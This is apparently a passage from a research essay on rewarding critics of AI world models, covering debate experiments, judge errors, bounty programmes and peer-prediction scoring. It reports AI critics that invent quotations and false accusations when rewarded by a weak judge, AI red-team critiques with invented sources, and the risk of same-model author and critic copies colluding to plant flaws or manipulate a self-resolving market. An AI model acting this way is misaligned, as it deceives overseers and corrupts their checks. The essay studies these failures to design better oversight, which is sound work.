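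Even with the limit, the critic didn't become honest. It learned to point out steps the solver had skipped, but also to nitpick the wording of problems. Early in training it often conceded, but by the end it rarely did, even though its standard instructions told it to confirm correct solutions. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the question. Anyone who rewards critics only for votes against the author should expect this, because a critic gets no reward for admitting that a model is sound.

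Kenton and colleagues also froze the solver and trained only the critic, using the correct answers to set its reward. The critic learned reasonably well when rewarded for correctly saying whether a solution was right, but improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. They suggest that the judge was too noisy or too hard to sway, but they didn't investigate the cause. Since the critic could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones, the difficulty was probably in getting the judge to agree. Anyone who relies on such a judge to decide rewards may often fail to reward critics who are right.

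Prover-estimator debate has much less experimental support. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tested it on reading-comprehension questions with Llama models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. The smallest estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the provers often wrote subclaims that had little to do with the original claim. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and the way models learn, and say the problem isn't only scale. That conclusion seems premature, since these models are tiny by current standards and the debates were shallow.

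### When a critique helps the judge

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested existing models, without further training, on programming problems and grid puzzles. A strong model proposed an answer, a critic of the same strength agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged. In three of five pairings, the judge scored 7 to 16 points higher with the critic than with the proposer alone, mostly because it accepted fewer wrong answers. In the other two, the critic made no difference.

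In the successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In one of the other pairings, the judge did its own checking in 67–82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. With a critic, it tended to summarise the critique instead. Elasky and colleagues recommend testing for both conditions before using a critic. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but the test is sensible and takes fairly few resources.

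Earlier studies had mixed results. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that judges in 2023 and 2024 experiments did better with two debaters than with a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) also compared debate with judges who answered alone, and debate did not consistently do better when the judge had the same information as the debaters. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), training the debaters raised the judge's accuracy by four points. But two advisers who never saw each other's arguments were almost as helpful, which suggests the judge gained more from the information than from the rebuttals.

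Human judges also benefit from debate, though not enough to make them reliable. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, collected judgments from 507 people about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. Accuracy rose from 41% to 58% among people who read a debate and answered alone, but went from 51% to 49% among those who questioned a single adviser. AI judges varied, with GPT-5.2 improving from 85% to 90% and Claude Sonnet 4 dropping from 85% to 79%, though that drop may be due to chance. Both models are well behind today's best.

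An accuracy of 58% is a poor basis for payments. If a judge is right 58% of the time about sound and baseless objections alike, the deposit on a £4,000 prize has to be at least £2,900 to make baseless objections unprofitable on average. Many critics with a reasonable worry wouldn't risk that much.

### Judges who make the same mistakes

A critic's reward can depend heavily on the choice of judge. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, AI judges looked for shortcuts in the same 300 solutions. Claude and Gemini each flagged about 26% of them, and GPT-5.2 flagged 46%. The judges also missed shortcuts in problems they couldn't solve themselves, which suggests that a weak judge may struggle to assess a sophisticated world model.

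A panel could even out these differences if its members made different mistakes, but they often make the same ones. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that, on one benchmark, errors within juries of the same model had correlations of 0.94–0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66–0.71 for MiniMax models. At a correlation of 0.7, five votes carry about as much information as 1.3 independent ones. Mixing model families didn't make the errors independent either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that a jury of three language models gave the same wrong answer as a judging model called Jev in 82 of 83 cases where Jev was confidently wrong.

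The world model's author may share these errors. If the author and the judges all learned from textbooks that multiply failure rates, they could all find the assumption of independence natural. Some judges also tend to accept what they are shown. In *SLMJury* (2026), the three best small judges made 60–65% of their errors by accepting a wrong answer, and a judge with that tendency would probably side with the author. Human judges have systematic biases as well, as Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn in *Confirmation Bias*, so programmes that pay for arguments based on human verdicts also have this problem. Scoring critics against each other would remove the judge, but critics can share errors too.

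Letting judges talk to each other can make their verdicts less accurate. Carro and colleagues gave some AI judges true background beliefs and others false ones, then had them discuss a debate in panels. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority abandoned a correct answer 26% of the time and a wrong one 18% of the time. Requiring a consensus cut accuracy from 49% to 44%. Discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64% in panels of seven judges drawn from different models, but those judges also had different personas, which may explain some of the gain.

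Human judges did best when their separate votes were combined and weighted by confidence, with accuracy rising from 46% before the debate to 65% after it. Anyone rewarding critiques would probably want separate votes from a mixed panel of AI models, a combination that Carro and colleagues didn't test.

### Paid rebuttals and planted flaws

A payer can also reward rebuttals. If the judge rejects an objection, the critic's deposit could go to whoever showed what was wrong with it. Other critics should be able to compete for that money, because the model's author may not know the subject well enough to answer the objection.

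The evidence on rebuttals is mixed. When Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge, letting the solver answer the critique kept the judge more accurate during training. The solver's accuracy then nearly matched its accuracy with the stronger judge and no rebuttal. Elasky and colleagues found that removing rebuttals made almost no difference in the pairings where the critic helped. One likely reason is that the critics in Elasky's study had not trained against the judge, so there was less bluffing to expose. People and AI systems are also tempted to bluff in rebuttals. In the experiment with the weakened judge, the solver answered the critic with capital letters and accusations. The payer could require each rebuttal to cite a document or a calculation that the judge can check.

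The most useful safeguard may be to test the judge on objections that the payer already knows to be sound or unsound. The payer could prepare two versions of the hospital's documents, one with a contract for ordinary diesel and one with a contract for winter-grade fuel. A good judge would uphold the cold-fuel objection only for the first version. The test would catch a judge that gives the same verdict on both versions, a problem Zhang and Beheshti found in tests on medical notes.

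The payer can also use these tests to set the deposit. If the judge upholds 10 of 100 baseless objections, the true rate is probably between 5% and 18%, and a deposit of about £900 on a £4,000 prize would be enough even at 18%. The payer has to repeat the test with objections from the latest critics, since a judge that rejected earlier baseless objections may uphold newer ones. On planted cases, the payer can also do without the judge and reward critics for correctly saying whether a flaw is present, which was the easier of the two things to learn in the maths experiment. That gives critics a reason to admit when a model is sound, provided they can't tell which cases are planted.

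A planted arithmetic error is easy to make but probably too easy to find. Deleting a variable from a model known to need it is a better test, because the only errors that all the AI reviewers missed in Litvak's study were deletions. But the payer can delete only variables that someone has already thought of, so the judge's score on these tests is weak evidence of how well it would handle causes of failure that nobody has thought of.

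## Prizes and bounties that have paid for arguments

Nobody seems to have run a judged contest for critiques of AI world models, but several organisations have paid for critiques that only people could judge. The critics criticised a funder's beliefs about AI, a charity evaluator's spreadsheets, published psychology papers and a program that crops photos.

### Paying for a change of mind

In 2022 the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund tied to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered up to $1.5m for published analysis that changed its mind about AI. It listed its probabilities about artificial general intelligence (AGI) and how far an entry had to move them. These estimates were Nick Beckstead's, who worked at the fund and defined AGI roughly as AI that can cheaply replace human labour in any job.

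The table adds the likelihood ratio that evidence would need to produce each change.

| Claim | Stated probability | To win $500,000 | Likelihood ratio | To win $1.5m | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| If AGI arrives by 2070, losing control of it ruins humanity's future | 15% | 7% or 35% | 2.3 or 3.1 | below 3% or above 75% | 5.7 or 17 |
| AGI arrives by 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | 2.3 or 3.3 | below 3% or above 75% | 8.1 or 12 |
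| AGI arrives by 2100 | 60% | 30% | 3.5 | none offered | |

The generator critic needed a ratio of 20 to discredit the world model, so the fund was offering half a million dollars for much weaker evidence. That seems reasonable for questions on which strong evidence may not exist. But the evidence required depended on which side an entrant argued. On the first claim, winning $1.5m took a ratio of 5.7 for an entrant arguing that the risk was tiny and 17 for one arguing that disaster was likely.

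A payer could copy this rule by asking engineers how likely it is that the generators fail independently, before and after they read a critique. But the rule rewards persuasion, and a critic can persuade people by leaving out opposing evidence. It also pays nothing for showing that the original probability was right. The fund partly made up for this with a $200,000 prize for a new standard reference on any of the questions, even one that changed nobody's mind. It offered the same amount for the best critique of its position.

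The fund also had a conflict of interest as judge, because it saved money whenever it didn't change its mind. It therefore asked a panel of superforecasters to review some of the entries independently. If they thought the fund had wrongly withheld one of the big prizes, the entrant would get at least $200,000. The fund didn't promise to read every entry, explain its decisions or hear appeals.

The rule never got a proper test because FTX filed for bankruptcy while the contest was open. The fund's team resigned, and Beckstead wrote that the prizes would very probably never be paid. The next year Open Philanthropy (2023), another large funder, ran a successor with a fixed $225,000 for six winning entries. A funder that wants critics to spend months on an argument should probably put the prize money in escrow first.

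### Critiques of a charity evaluator's models

GiveWell recommends charities using spreadsheets that estimate how much good each programme does per dollar. These spreadsheets are fairly similar to a world model because people can read them, they rest on many doubtful assumptions, and checking a log wouldn't settle most disputes about them.

GiveWell's Change Our Mind contest in 2022 invited critiques that could substantially change its cost-effectiveness estimates. GiveWell staff judged the 49 entries and awarded $20,000 to each of two winners, $5,000 to each of eight runners-up and $500 to each of the other 39. GiveWell also gave $20,000 to the Happier Lives Institute for an earlier critique that had helped inspire the contest, which brought the total to $119,500.

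A researcher sorted the entries into 100 suggestions. GiveWell expected one winning entry, on water chlorination, to change its estimate for one programme by very roughly 5 to 10%. It thought the contest might shift money between programmes but probably wouldn't add or remove any recommended charity. The earlier critique, which nobody had offered a prize for, argued that the benefits of treating children for worms fade over time. It looked more consequential, because GiveWell expected it to cut the estimate for deworming by 10 to 30%.

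Several entrants noticed that something was wrong with the calculation of malaria deaths. None of them identified the problem, which GiveWell already knew about, but they had found the right part of the spreadsheet. They would have received nothing under a rule that paid only for a correct diagnosis.

The other winner, Noah Haber, criticised GiveWell's overall method of choosing programmes. If GiveWell funds whatever has the highest estimate, it will tend to pick programmes whose estimates are too high by luck, and these will often be the most uncertain ones. This is known as the optimizer's curse. Haber proposed simulating the uncertainty in every input and ranking programmes by a pessimistic result, such as the 20th percentile.

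A year later, GiveWell accepted part of this in *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* (2023). It promised to publish ranges for important inputs and, in some cases, for the final estimates. It refused to rank by the 20th percentile because it already marks down doubtful inputs, and a pessimistic ranking would correct for the same doubt twice. For example, it cuts the measured effect of deworming on adult income by 87%. GiveWell also admitted that neither its markdowns nor a simulation can address the possibility that it has modelled a programme wrongly. It doesn't expect ever to learn whose approach is better, since nobody observes the true values. A GiveWell researcher later acknowledged that the ranges for the final estimates were still missing.

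The prize money led people to consider a structural objection seriously and brought some change in practice, but it did not settle who was right. That may be about the best a sponsor can hope for from a contest like this.

GiveWell's own staff seem to have found more. In 2023 an internal team examined its four top charities and found four mistakes and ten areas that needed more work. *Progress on Issues We Identified During Top Charities Red Teaming* (Clark, 2025) reports that GiveWell thought these could add $5–40m of grants in 2024 and remove another $5–40m, out of about $325m. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the staff knew the models well and worked on the programmes with the most money at stake, but it still counts in favour of paying some critics a salary.

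### Grading by severity

In its 2021 bias bounty, Twitter asked outsiders to find harms in its photo-cropping program. Entrants had a week to submit code that reproduced the harm, an argument for why it mattered and a suggested grade for their own work. *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (Kucenko, Dennler and He, 2025) reports that four judges awarded points for the type of harm and multiplied them by factors such as its severity, the number of people affected and the quality of the evidence.

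Five entrants shared $7,000. The $3,500 first prize went to an entry showing that the program preferred slimmer, younger and lighter-skinned faces. Other entries found that it rarely chose people with white hair in group photos and favoured English over Arabic script in memes. In Twitter's *Sharing learnings from the first algorithmic bias bounty challenge*, the organisers said the hardest part was writing a rubric concrete enough to compare entries but broad enough to cover harms they hadn't thought of.

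The multiplier for the number of people affected drew criticism because it discourages people from looking for harms to small groups. The same multiplier, applied to critiques of a world model, would discourage critics from looking for errors about rare conditions, such as severely cold storm days.

The bounty seems to have changed little. Twitter had already begun phasing out automatic photo cropping. It said it would use the rubric in its own risk assessments, but it held no further public bias bounties. AlgorithmWatch complained in *Twitter’s algorithmic bias bug bounty could be the way forward* that the company had opened up a relatively unimportant algorithm, and that everyone outside the top five went unpaid.

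The ERROR programme at the University of Bern pays reviewers to look for mistakes in influential psychology papers. It also pays more for more serious errors, but reviewers who find nothing are still paid. Nature's *Cash for catching scientific errors* (2024) gives the rates. A reviewer earns up to 1,000 Swiss francs for checking a paper, plus a bonus of up to 2,500 francs that depends on how serious the errors are. The paper's author gets 250 francs for cooperating and another 250 if the reviewer finds only minor errors or none. The organisers decide how serious each error is, according to the University of Bern's *ERROR* page.

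With the base fee, a critic earns something even for confirming that a model is sound. But a clean review doesn't prove much. After the first review found only minor errors, the paper's author ran a simulation and estimated a 96% chance that at least one error remained in his dataset.

ERROR started in February 2024 with 250,000 francs and planned 100 reviews in four years. By July 2025 it had published four, as its co-founder Malte Elson wrote in *The ERROR project*. One of these found a major error that affected a core conclusion. The programme was slow partly because it needs authors' consent, and in its first months it got consent for only 17 of 134 papers. Qualified reviewers without a conflict of interest were also scarce. *ERЯOR*, a 2026 talk by Elson, Hussey and colleagues, still listed estimating the programme's costs and benefits as a goal. Someone paying for a world model could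 avoid the consent problem by making review a condition of accepting the model.

When critics are paid more for more severe flaws, they have a reason to exaggerate severity. The Linux news site LWN quotes a complaint about software bug reports that "every report is labeled critical". It helps to have someone other than the critic grade severity, as ERROR does, but that person then has to study every inflated claim.

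### When reports cost almost nothing to write

The best-documented case of a bounty flooded with bad reports is curl's. Curl is a widely used open-source tool for transferring data, and the project opened its bounty in April 2019. People could submit written claims of security flaws, and a small team had to check whether each flaw existed.

AI made such claims very easy to write. LWN describes how curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, first tried to discourage them. He asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but people stopped admitting it after three or four reports. He banned offenders, but they could open a new account the next day. Public shaming worked a little. In January 2026 he announced *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, and the programme closed at the end of that month. The project blamed "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith" in a notice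 quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*.

In April, Stenberg (2026) reported in *High-Quality Chaos* that junk reports were no longer a problem. Although curl now paid nothing, reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, which was itself more than double the earlier rate. According to daily.dev's summary of the post, also titled *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), the share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities had returned to 15–16%, and nearly all reports showed signs of AI assistance. Curl was on course to publish a record of nearly 50 vulnerabilities that year.

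The end of the bounty probably drove away some people who only wanted the money. But that alone should have reduced the number of reports, so better AI models must have played a large part. Even before the bounty closed, Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections, according to *curl Removes Bug Bounties* (2026). Nobody knows what would happen if curl started paying again.

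A flood of arguments could be harder to handle than a flood of bug reports. A developer can often check a reported bug by running the code, but an engineer who reads that two failures share a cause has to investigate.

GiveWell's *What We Learned from Using AI to Red Team Our Research* (2025) gives some idea of the work involved. GiveWell asked AI models for critiques of its research in six areas, usually about 15 per area. Staff judged that about 85% of the critiques either rested on misunderstandings or were unlikely to affect the conclusions. By December 2025, their informal impression was that about 30% were relevant. Today's models are much stronger than the ones they used.

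Some of the useful critiques were structural. One was that GiveWell judges a malnutrition programme by weighing children when they enter treatment and when they leave. Children enter when they are at their worst, so some would have gained weight anyway. GiveWell hadn't considered this, and agreed that it probably inflates the estimate. Another was that the water models treat chlorine as either present or absent, when its effect depends on concentration and time. But the AI models also invented sources, including focus groups that never took place, and estimated the size of each problem without a solid basis. A payer shouldn't base the reward for an AI's critique on the AI's own estimate of severity.

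Each report took a person about 75 minutes, mostly for reading. A report had 15 critiques, 15% of them useful, so each useful critique took roughly half an hour. GiveWell could manage this workload because it chose how many reports to request. If a thousand outsiders had each sent one, its staff would have spent about a thousand hours reading them. In 2022, GiveWell generously paid $500 for every entry that met the criteria, but doing so now would be expensive.

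### A deposit that deters guesses

None of these programmes seems to have charged critics a deposit. The deposit range in the discussion of judges is based on the assumption that critics know whether their objections are sound, but in practice they are usually unsure, and an AI critic can submit a guess almost for free.

Suppose the hospital's payer offers £4,000 for an objection that its reviewers uphold. The reviewers uphold 80% of sound objections and 10% of baseless ones. One critic has read the engine manual and the fuel contract, and is 90% sure that cold could stop both generators. Another asks a language model for a list of things that might go wrong, and each item has a 5% chance of being sound.

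| | Researched objection | Guess |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that reviewers uphold it | 73% | 13.5% |
| Cost of preparing it | £200 | £1 |
| Expected profit without a deposit | £2,720 | £539 |
| Expected profit with a £1,000 deposit | £2,450 | −£326 |

If no deposit is required, someone who sends a thousand guesses can expect to make more than half a million pounds, provided the payer has enough money to cover it. A deposit of between about £630 and £10,000 makes the guesses lose money on average, while the researched objection is still worth filing.

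The payer should stay near the bottom of that range. Before counting their time, critics must be about 14% sure they are right to break even at £1,000, but only 6% sure at £650. An objection about patients losing their ventilators is worth hearing even if the critic is only 10% sure of it.

Deposits exclude people who have no money to put down, and they would probably have driven away the unpaid reporters who now send curl its good reports. The payer could instead give each new critic one free submission and grant more for each objection the reviewers uphold, so that critics risk their future access instead of cash. This works only if critics can't easily start again under a new name, as the people Stenberg banned could. Payers can also limit everyone's submissions, as the organisers of the student contest on rival models came to recommend. A limit makes critics choose their best objections,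 provided that one operator can't open many accounts.

An AI developer that trains its own critics has an easier job. It knows which critic submitted each objection, can give negative rewards, and can limit how many objections each critic submits.

### Duplicates and flaws the author already knew about

Software bounties generally don't pay for rediscovering a known flaw. If the payer rewards only the first report, critics will rush to file half-finished objections. If it divides the reward among everyone who reports the same flaw, an operator can file under many names to collect a larger share. The Future Fund would award each of its largest prizes at most once, and reserved the right to split a prize between entries that changed its mind only when combined.

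Duplicates are harder to identify among arguments than among bugs. "The generators use the same fuel" and "the failures aren't independent" may be the same objection. But cold fuel and overload are different objections to the same line of the world model, and the hospital would have to deal with both. It seems sensible to treat two objections as duplicates if one repair would answer both. AI critics that share a base model will probably send many duplicates, so the payer needs a quick way to group them before anyone reads them closely.

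Authors may also say that they already knew about a flaw. GiveWell's staff had already thought of three of the four water critiques they judged worth considering, but those concerns weren't in the documents they gave the AI models. Without a record, a payer can't tell whether such a claim is true or an excuse not to pay. The author could deposit a dated list of known weaknesses before critics start, and the payer could refuse to reward anything on it. Twitter did something similar by publishing its own analysis first and asking entrants to go substantially beyond it.

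### Flaws planted for a partner

If a critic earns £10,000 for finding a serious flaw, the author can insert one, tell a friendly critic where it is and split the money. A reader of *The ERROR project* raised this possibility about scientific papers. The project's pay rates alone wouldn't prevent it, since the author would give up a 250-franc bonus and the reviewer could gain 2,500 francs.

ERROR's organisers replied that they choose the papers themselves, don't accept nominations from authors and don't let authors pick their reviewers. They also select papers that are already influential, so an author would have to plant an error, wait years for citations and then risk their career for a few thousand francs. World models wouldn't have the protection of this wait, because critics would start work as soon as the author submitted the model.

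The payer can instead fine the author for each flaw that reviewers uphold. Let *B* be the critic's bounty and *L* the author's fine. If the author and critic plant a flaw that nobody else would find, together they gain *B* − *L*, which is a profit when the fine is smaller than the bounty. If the fine is larger, a critic that finds a genuine flaw can sell its silence to the author, and together they gain *L* − *B*. Only a fine equal to the bounty makes both schemes unprofitable.

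Independent critics give the payer more room. Suppose there is a chance *r* that someone else reports the flaw, and that in a planting scheme this person gets in first. Planting and silence are then both unprofitable on average if

$$(1-r)\,B \le L \le \frac{B}{1-r}$$

With a £10,000 bounty and *r* at 50%, any fine from £5,000 to £20,000 works. But authors who want to plant a flaw will choose one that outsiders are unlikely to find, which pushes *r* towards zero and so favours a fine close to the bounty.

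Authors are also fined for honest mistakes. An honest author who expects reviewers to uphold three serious flaws would expect to owe £30,000, and might refuse the job or make the model too vague to fault. The payer can compensate by raising the author's fixed fee by £30,000. Planting a fourth flaw would still cost the author £10,000.

Assigning critics at random is a useful second defence, because an author can't make a deal with a critic it can't identify. This may work less well when the author and critic are copies of the same AI model. They might coordinate without communicating, because each could predict where the other would hide a flaw or look for one. Making the author's fine equal to the critic's bounty would remove their joint profit, but the payer would be safer hiring at least some critics built on a different model.

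## Scoring critics against each other when the truth stays hidden

A thorough review of one assumption might take engineers weeks, and a world model may contain thousands of assumptions. A payer who can't afford to check every objection can use peer-based scoring, which pays critics according to how their reports compare with one another's. This suits structural flaws because nobody has to observe the truth, but critics can all be wrong in the same way and still get paid.

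### Predicting another critic's report

Suppose two AI critics separately examine the assumption that the hospital's generators fail independently. Everyone expects about 10% of such assumptions to be unjustified. Each critic finds a problem in 80% of the unjustified ones and mistakenly finds one in 10% of the sound ones.

Rewarding the critics simply for agreeing would be a mistake. When one critic finds a problem, there is only a 43% chance that the other has found one too, since the first critic's finding could be a false alarm, and the other critic might miss a real flaw. The first critic would therefore be more likely to be rewarded if it reported nothing.

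Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed a better rule, called peer prediction, in 2005. A program turns each critic's report into a forecast of the other's report, then grades that forecast with a proper scoring rule. The program forecasts a 43% chance that the other critic will report a flaw if the first critic reports one, and a 12% chance if the first critic reports none. The table shows the critic's expected logarithmic score when the other critic is honest.

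| What the critic found | Score if it reports a flaw | Score if it reports no flaw |
|---|---|---|
| A problem | −0.68 | −0.99 |
| No problem | −0.59 | −0.36 |

The payer can add a fixed sum to make the payments positive. In both rows, the critic earns the most by being honest because honesty makes the program's forecast match the critic's real belief. Honest reporting is therefore an equilibrium, meaning neither critic can expect to gain by lying while the other tells the truth.

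Honest reporting isn't the only equilibrium. If both critics always report no flaw, each scores −0.12, compared with an average of −0.42 when both are honest. Neither has a reason to change, and whoever rewards them learns nothing. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) shows that a slight change to the scoring can make honesty score higher than any other equilibrium, including uninformative ones like this. That helps if critics settle on whichever equilibrium scores highest.

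Peer prediction also requires the critics' findings to be related. If they aren't, one critic's evidence can't help predict the other's report, and *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) notes that a critic who always gives the same report then scores at least as well as one who reports honestly.

### Answers that are more common than expected

The program in this example requires figures for how often assumptions are unjustified and how often critics are wrong, which a payer rarely has. The Bayesian truth serum, which Prelec published in 2004, doesn't need these figures. Each critic gives an answer and also predicts what share of the critics will give each answer. An answer earns more if it is more common than the critics predicted.

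Let *x̄ₖ* be the share of critics who give answer *k*, and let *ȳₖ* be the geometric mean of their predictions for that share. A critic who gives answer *k* and predicts shares *y* receives

$$\ln\frac{\bar{x}_k}{\bar{y}_k} + \sum_j \bar{x}_j \ln\frac{y_j}{\bar{x}_j}$$

The sum on the right rewards accurate predictions, and the term on the left rewards answers that are surprisingly common. With many critics like the two above, those who found a problem predict that 43% will report a flaw, and the rest predict 12%. If the assumption is unjustified, 80% report a flaw but the geometric mean of the predictions is 33%, so reporting a flaw scores ln(0.80/0.33), or 0.88. If the assumption is sound, 10% report a flaw against a mean prediction of 13%, and reporting a flaw loses 0.29. On average, a critic that found a problem gains 0.26 from the left-hand term by reporting it and loses 0.50 by denying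 it.

Honesty is an equilibrium when the group is large. If everyone gives the same answer and predicts that everyone will, they all score zero, so this collusion is less tempting than under peer prediction. But the rule penalizes a critic that notices something nobody else can see. If one critic in a hundred reports the cold-fuel problem and the others predicted that 12% would, it loses about 2.5 points for that answer.

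Reciprocal scoring, which Karger and colleagues proposed in 2021, rewards forecasters for predicting the forecasts of another skilled group. This encourages a critic to report what it expects others to say instead of what it believes. For example, a critic that has found a problem might believe there is a 47% chance that an assumption in the world model is unjustified, but expect another critic working alone to say 22% on average. It would then do best to say 22% too. It would have less reason to do this if the other forecasters pooled their evidence first, because their forecast would then be closer to the truth.

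### A market settled by its own last forecast

In *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023) pool evidence by having forecasters report one after another. For example, the payer might ask critics, "Would a thorough review find this independence assumption unjustified?"

1. The payer posts an opening forecast of 10%.
2. A critic reads all the forecasts so far, adds its own evidence and posts a new one. Each critic does this once.
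3. After every report, a program ends the market with a small probability α.
4. The last *k* critics get a flat fee. The payer scores everyone else by how far they moved the forecast towards the final one.

If a critic changes the forecast from *p* to *q* and the final forecast is *r*, its payment is

$$b\sum_i r_i \ln\frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

This is the market scoring rule with the final forecast in place of the outcome. At £1,000 per unit, a critic that raises the forecast from 10% to 47% earns about £1,300 if the final forecast is 88%, and owes about £490 if it is 2%. The final forecast is a reasonable substitute for the truth because it draws on all the critics' evidence. One critic may have read the engine manual, another the fuel contract and another the maintenance schedule.

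A critic might still try to mislead later critics. Srinivasan and colleagues give an example where a forecaster who believes the probability is 49% does much better by reporting 99%, because the next forecaster has almost no information and so repeats the false figure.

The same thing could happen at the hospital. Suppose a critic has found no problem and believes the chance of a flaw is 2%. It could pretend to have found one and report 47%. The table shows its expected payoff at £1,000 per unit if later critics believe its report.

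| Later critics with evidence of their own | Honest report | False report |
|---|---|---|
| None | £45 | £448 |
| One | £45 | −£15 |
| Five | £45 | −£397 |

Evidence from later critics removes the effect of an earlier critic's lie. The last few critics have too few successors for this to work, so they get a flat fee instead.

The general formula for *k*, which doesn't depend on the opening forecast, requires ten later critics as good as these. It would require more than 660 if each critic found only 30% of unjustified assumptions and wrongly objected to 20% of sound ones. The formula is conservative, but the difference shows how much the method depends on well-informed critics. With ten flat fees and a target of 20 scored critics on average, the payer would set α to 1/30, and a critic joining the market would have a 29% chance of being among the last ten.

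### What the guarantee assumes

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest reporting is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium. Whatever reports a critic has seen, it can't expect to gain by lying if it believes that the other critics are honest. The proof relies on several assumptions:

- Critics reason perfectly about probabilities, care only about their expected payment, and know this about one another.
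- They start with the same beliefs about how each kind of evidence relates to the answer.
- Different evidence always leads to a different forecast, so later critics can infer what an earlier one saw.
- Once the true answer is fixed, one critic's evidence says nothing more about another's.
- Every critic has some evidence, but none has evidence close to conclusive.

*Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) raises similar concerns and adds that traders must have no stake in the outcome and that their forecasts must not affect it. An author whose contract depends on the assumption has a stake.

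It is especially doubtful that AI critics' evidence is independent. If ten critics read the same misprinted engine manual, the eleventh may count one mistake as ten separate pieces of evidence. The payer could ask each critic to attach its reasons and documents so that later critics can notice the repetition.

The market also has dishonest equilibria. If every critic posts the same forecast regardless of its evidence, none of the scored critics earns anything except possibly the first. This discourages collusion, though a critic can still copy the current forecast without evaluating anything and may receive a flat fee. Scoring everyone against the same final report prevents another exploit. If each critic were instead scored against the report a fixed, even number of steps later, critics could alternate between forecasts of 0% and 100% and collect unlimited payments.

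### Setting the final price

Suppose a world model's author would lose a £1m contract if the market rejected the model's assumption. In a simple self-resolving market, which pays everyone according to the closing price, the author could join and push the price towards zero. Manipulation is risky in an ordinary market because other traders can bet against it and profit when the truth comes out. If no outside event will settle the question, they can't rely on that profit, and the author may be able to set any price.

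The random ending makes this harder because the author can't know which report will be last. An author who controls three of thirty critics has about a 10% chance of making the final report, and its earlier reports matter less as honest critics add evidence. Srinivasan and colleagues also recommend averaging several final reports and suggest that a payer with *k* trusted critics could place them at the end.

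A 10% chance of a false safety certificate is still far too high for a hospital. The chance is even higher if the author can secretly run most of the critics, so the payer would need to know who operates each one. Trusted critics at the end seem the best defence, though a payer that has them might just ask them for a review.

A deeper problem is that each critic's honesty depends on expecting the others to be honest. That expectation seems reasonable if better evidence might eventually settle the question, but less so if everyone knows that only the last forecast will ever count. Even a small chance of a real review would help, because it would give critics a reason to care about the right answer.

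### Experiments with people

Srinivasan and colleagues left experiments to future work, but others have tried simpler self-resolving markets. Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams (2018), in *Self-resolving information markets*, found that people traded very similarly on self-resolving and ordinary markets. They suggest that the question is the only thing all traders can expect each other to notice, so everyone bets on it at face value.

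*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) reviews further experiments. In a study by Ahlstrom-Vij, self-resolving markets predicted the share of black balls as accurately as ordinary markets. In a study by Slamka and colleagues, self-resolving markets did slightly worse. The review suggests that participants in Ahlstrom-Vij's study may not have understood how the two kinds of market differed. That makes the study's results less useful for predicting how AI critics would behave, since training on the payments could teach a critic to exploit the difference even if nobody explained it.

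Peker's *Peer prediction markets to elicit unverifiable information* tests a different design. People buy an asset to answer yes or sell it to answer no. The asset's price is the share of yes answers that the organiser expected beforehand, and it will be worth the final share. In one experiment, the payments motivated people to seek out information that took effort to get. In another, people became more likely to admit to stigmatised behaviour that they could easily have denied. The first result matters for critics because reading a fuel contract takes more work than guessing.

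### Language models that score each other

In 2025 and 2026, several groups applied these rules to language models. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted peer prediction to free-form answers. A small language model, which they call the expert, estimates the probability of one participant's answer *Aₜ*. It then reads another participant's answer *Aₛ* and estimates the probability again. The participant who wrote *Aₛ* earns

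$$\ln P(A_t \mid A_s) - \ln P(A_t)$$

The idea is that honest, informative answers make other answers easier to predict. To test this, Qiu and colleagues first made an 8-billion-parameter Llama model less truthful by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs, each with a high-scoring and a low-scoring answer. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert model used for scoring had only 135 million parameters. Training on the verdicts of a 7-billion-parameter judge worked less well.

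Smaller experts often did better. Scores from a 0.5-billion-parameter expert had a correlation of 0.19 with correctness, compared with −0.16 for a 7-billion-parameter expert and 0.24 for a 7-billion-parameter judge. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak expert can't solve the problem alone, so its predictions depend heavily on the answer it reads, and a deceptive answer harms them more. They recommend choosing the expert by testing candidates on questions with known answers.

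The correlation between average scores and accuracy also varied by subject. It was 0.80 across areas of mathematics, about zero for the humanities, and −0.56 for general knowledge. Objections to a world model often mix reasoning with factual knowledge, so anyone using the method to reward them would have to test it on such objections.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, used a rule that gives no reward for uninformative agreement. Each pair of models judges the same two batches of answers. For each batch, let *a* be the number of answers both models accept, *b* the number only the first accepts, *c* the number only the second accepts, and *d* the number both reject. The reward is the product of the two batches' values of *ad* − *bc*. If a model accepts every answer, *d* and either *b* or *c* are zero, so the reward is zero.

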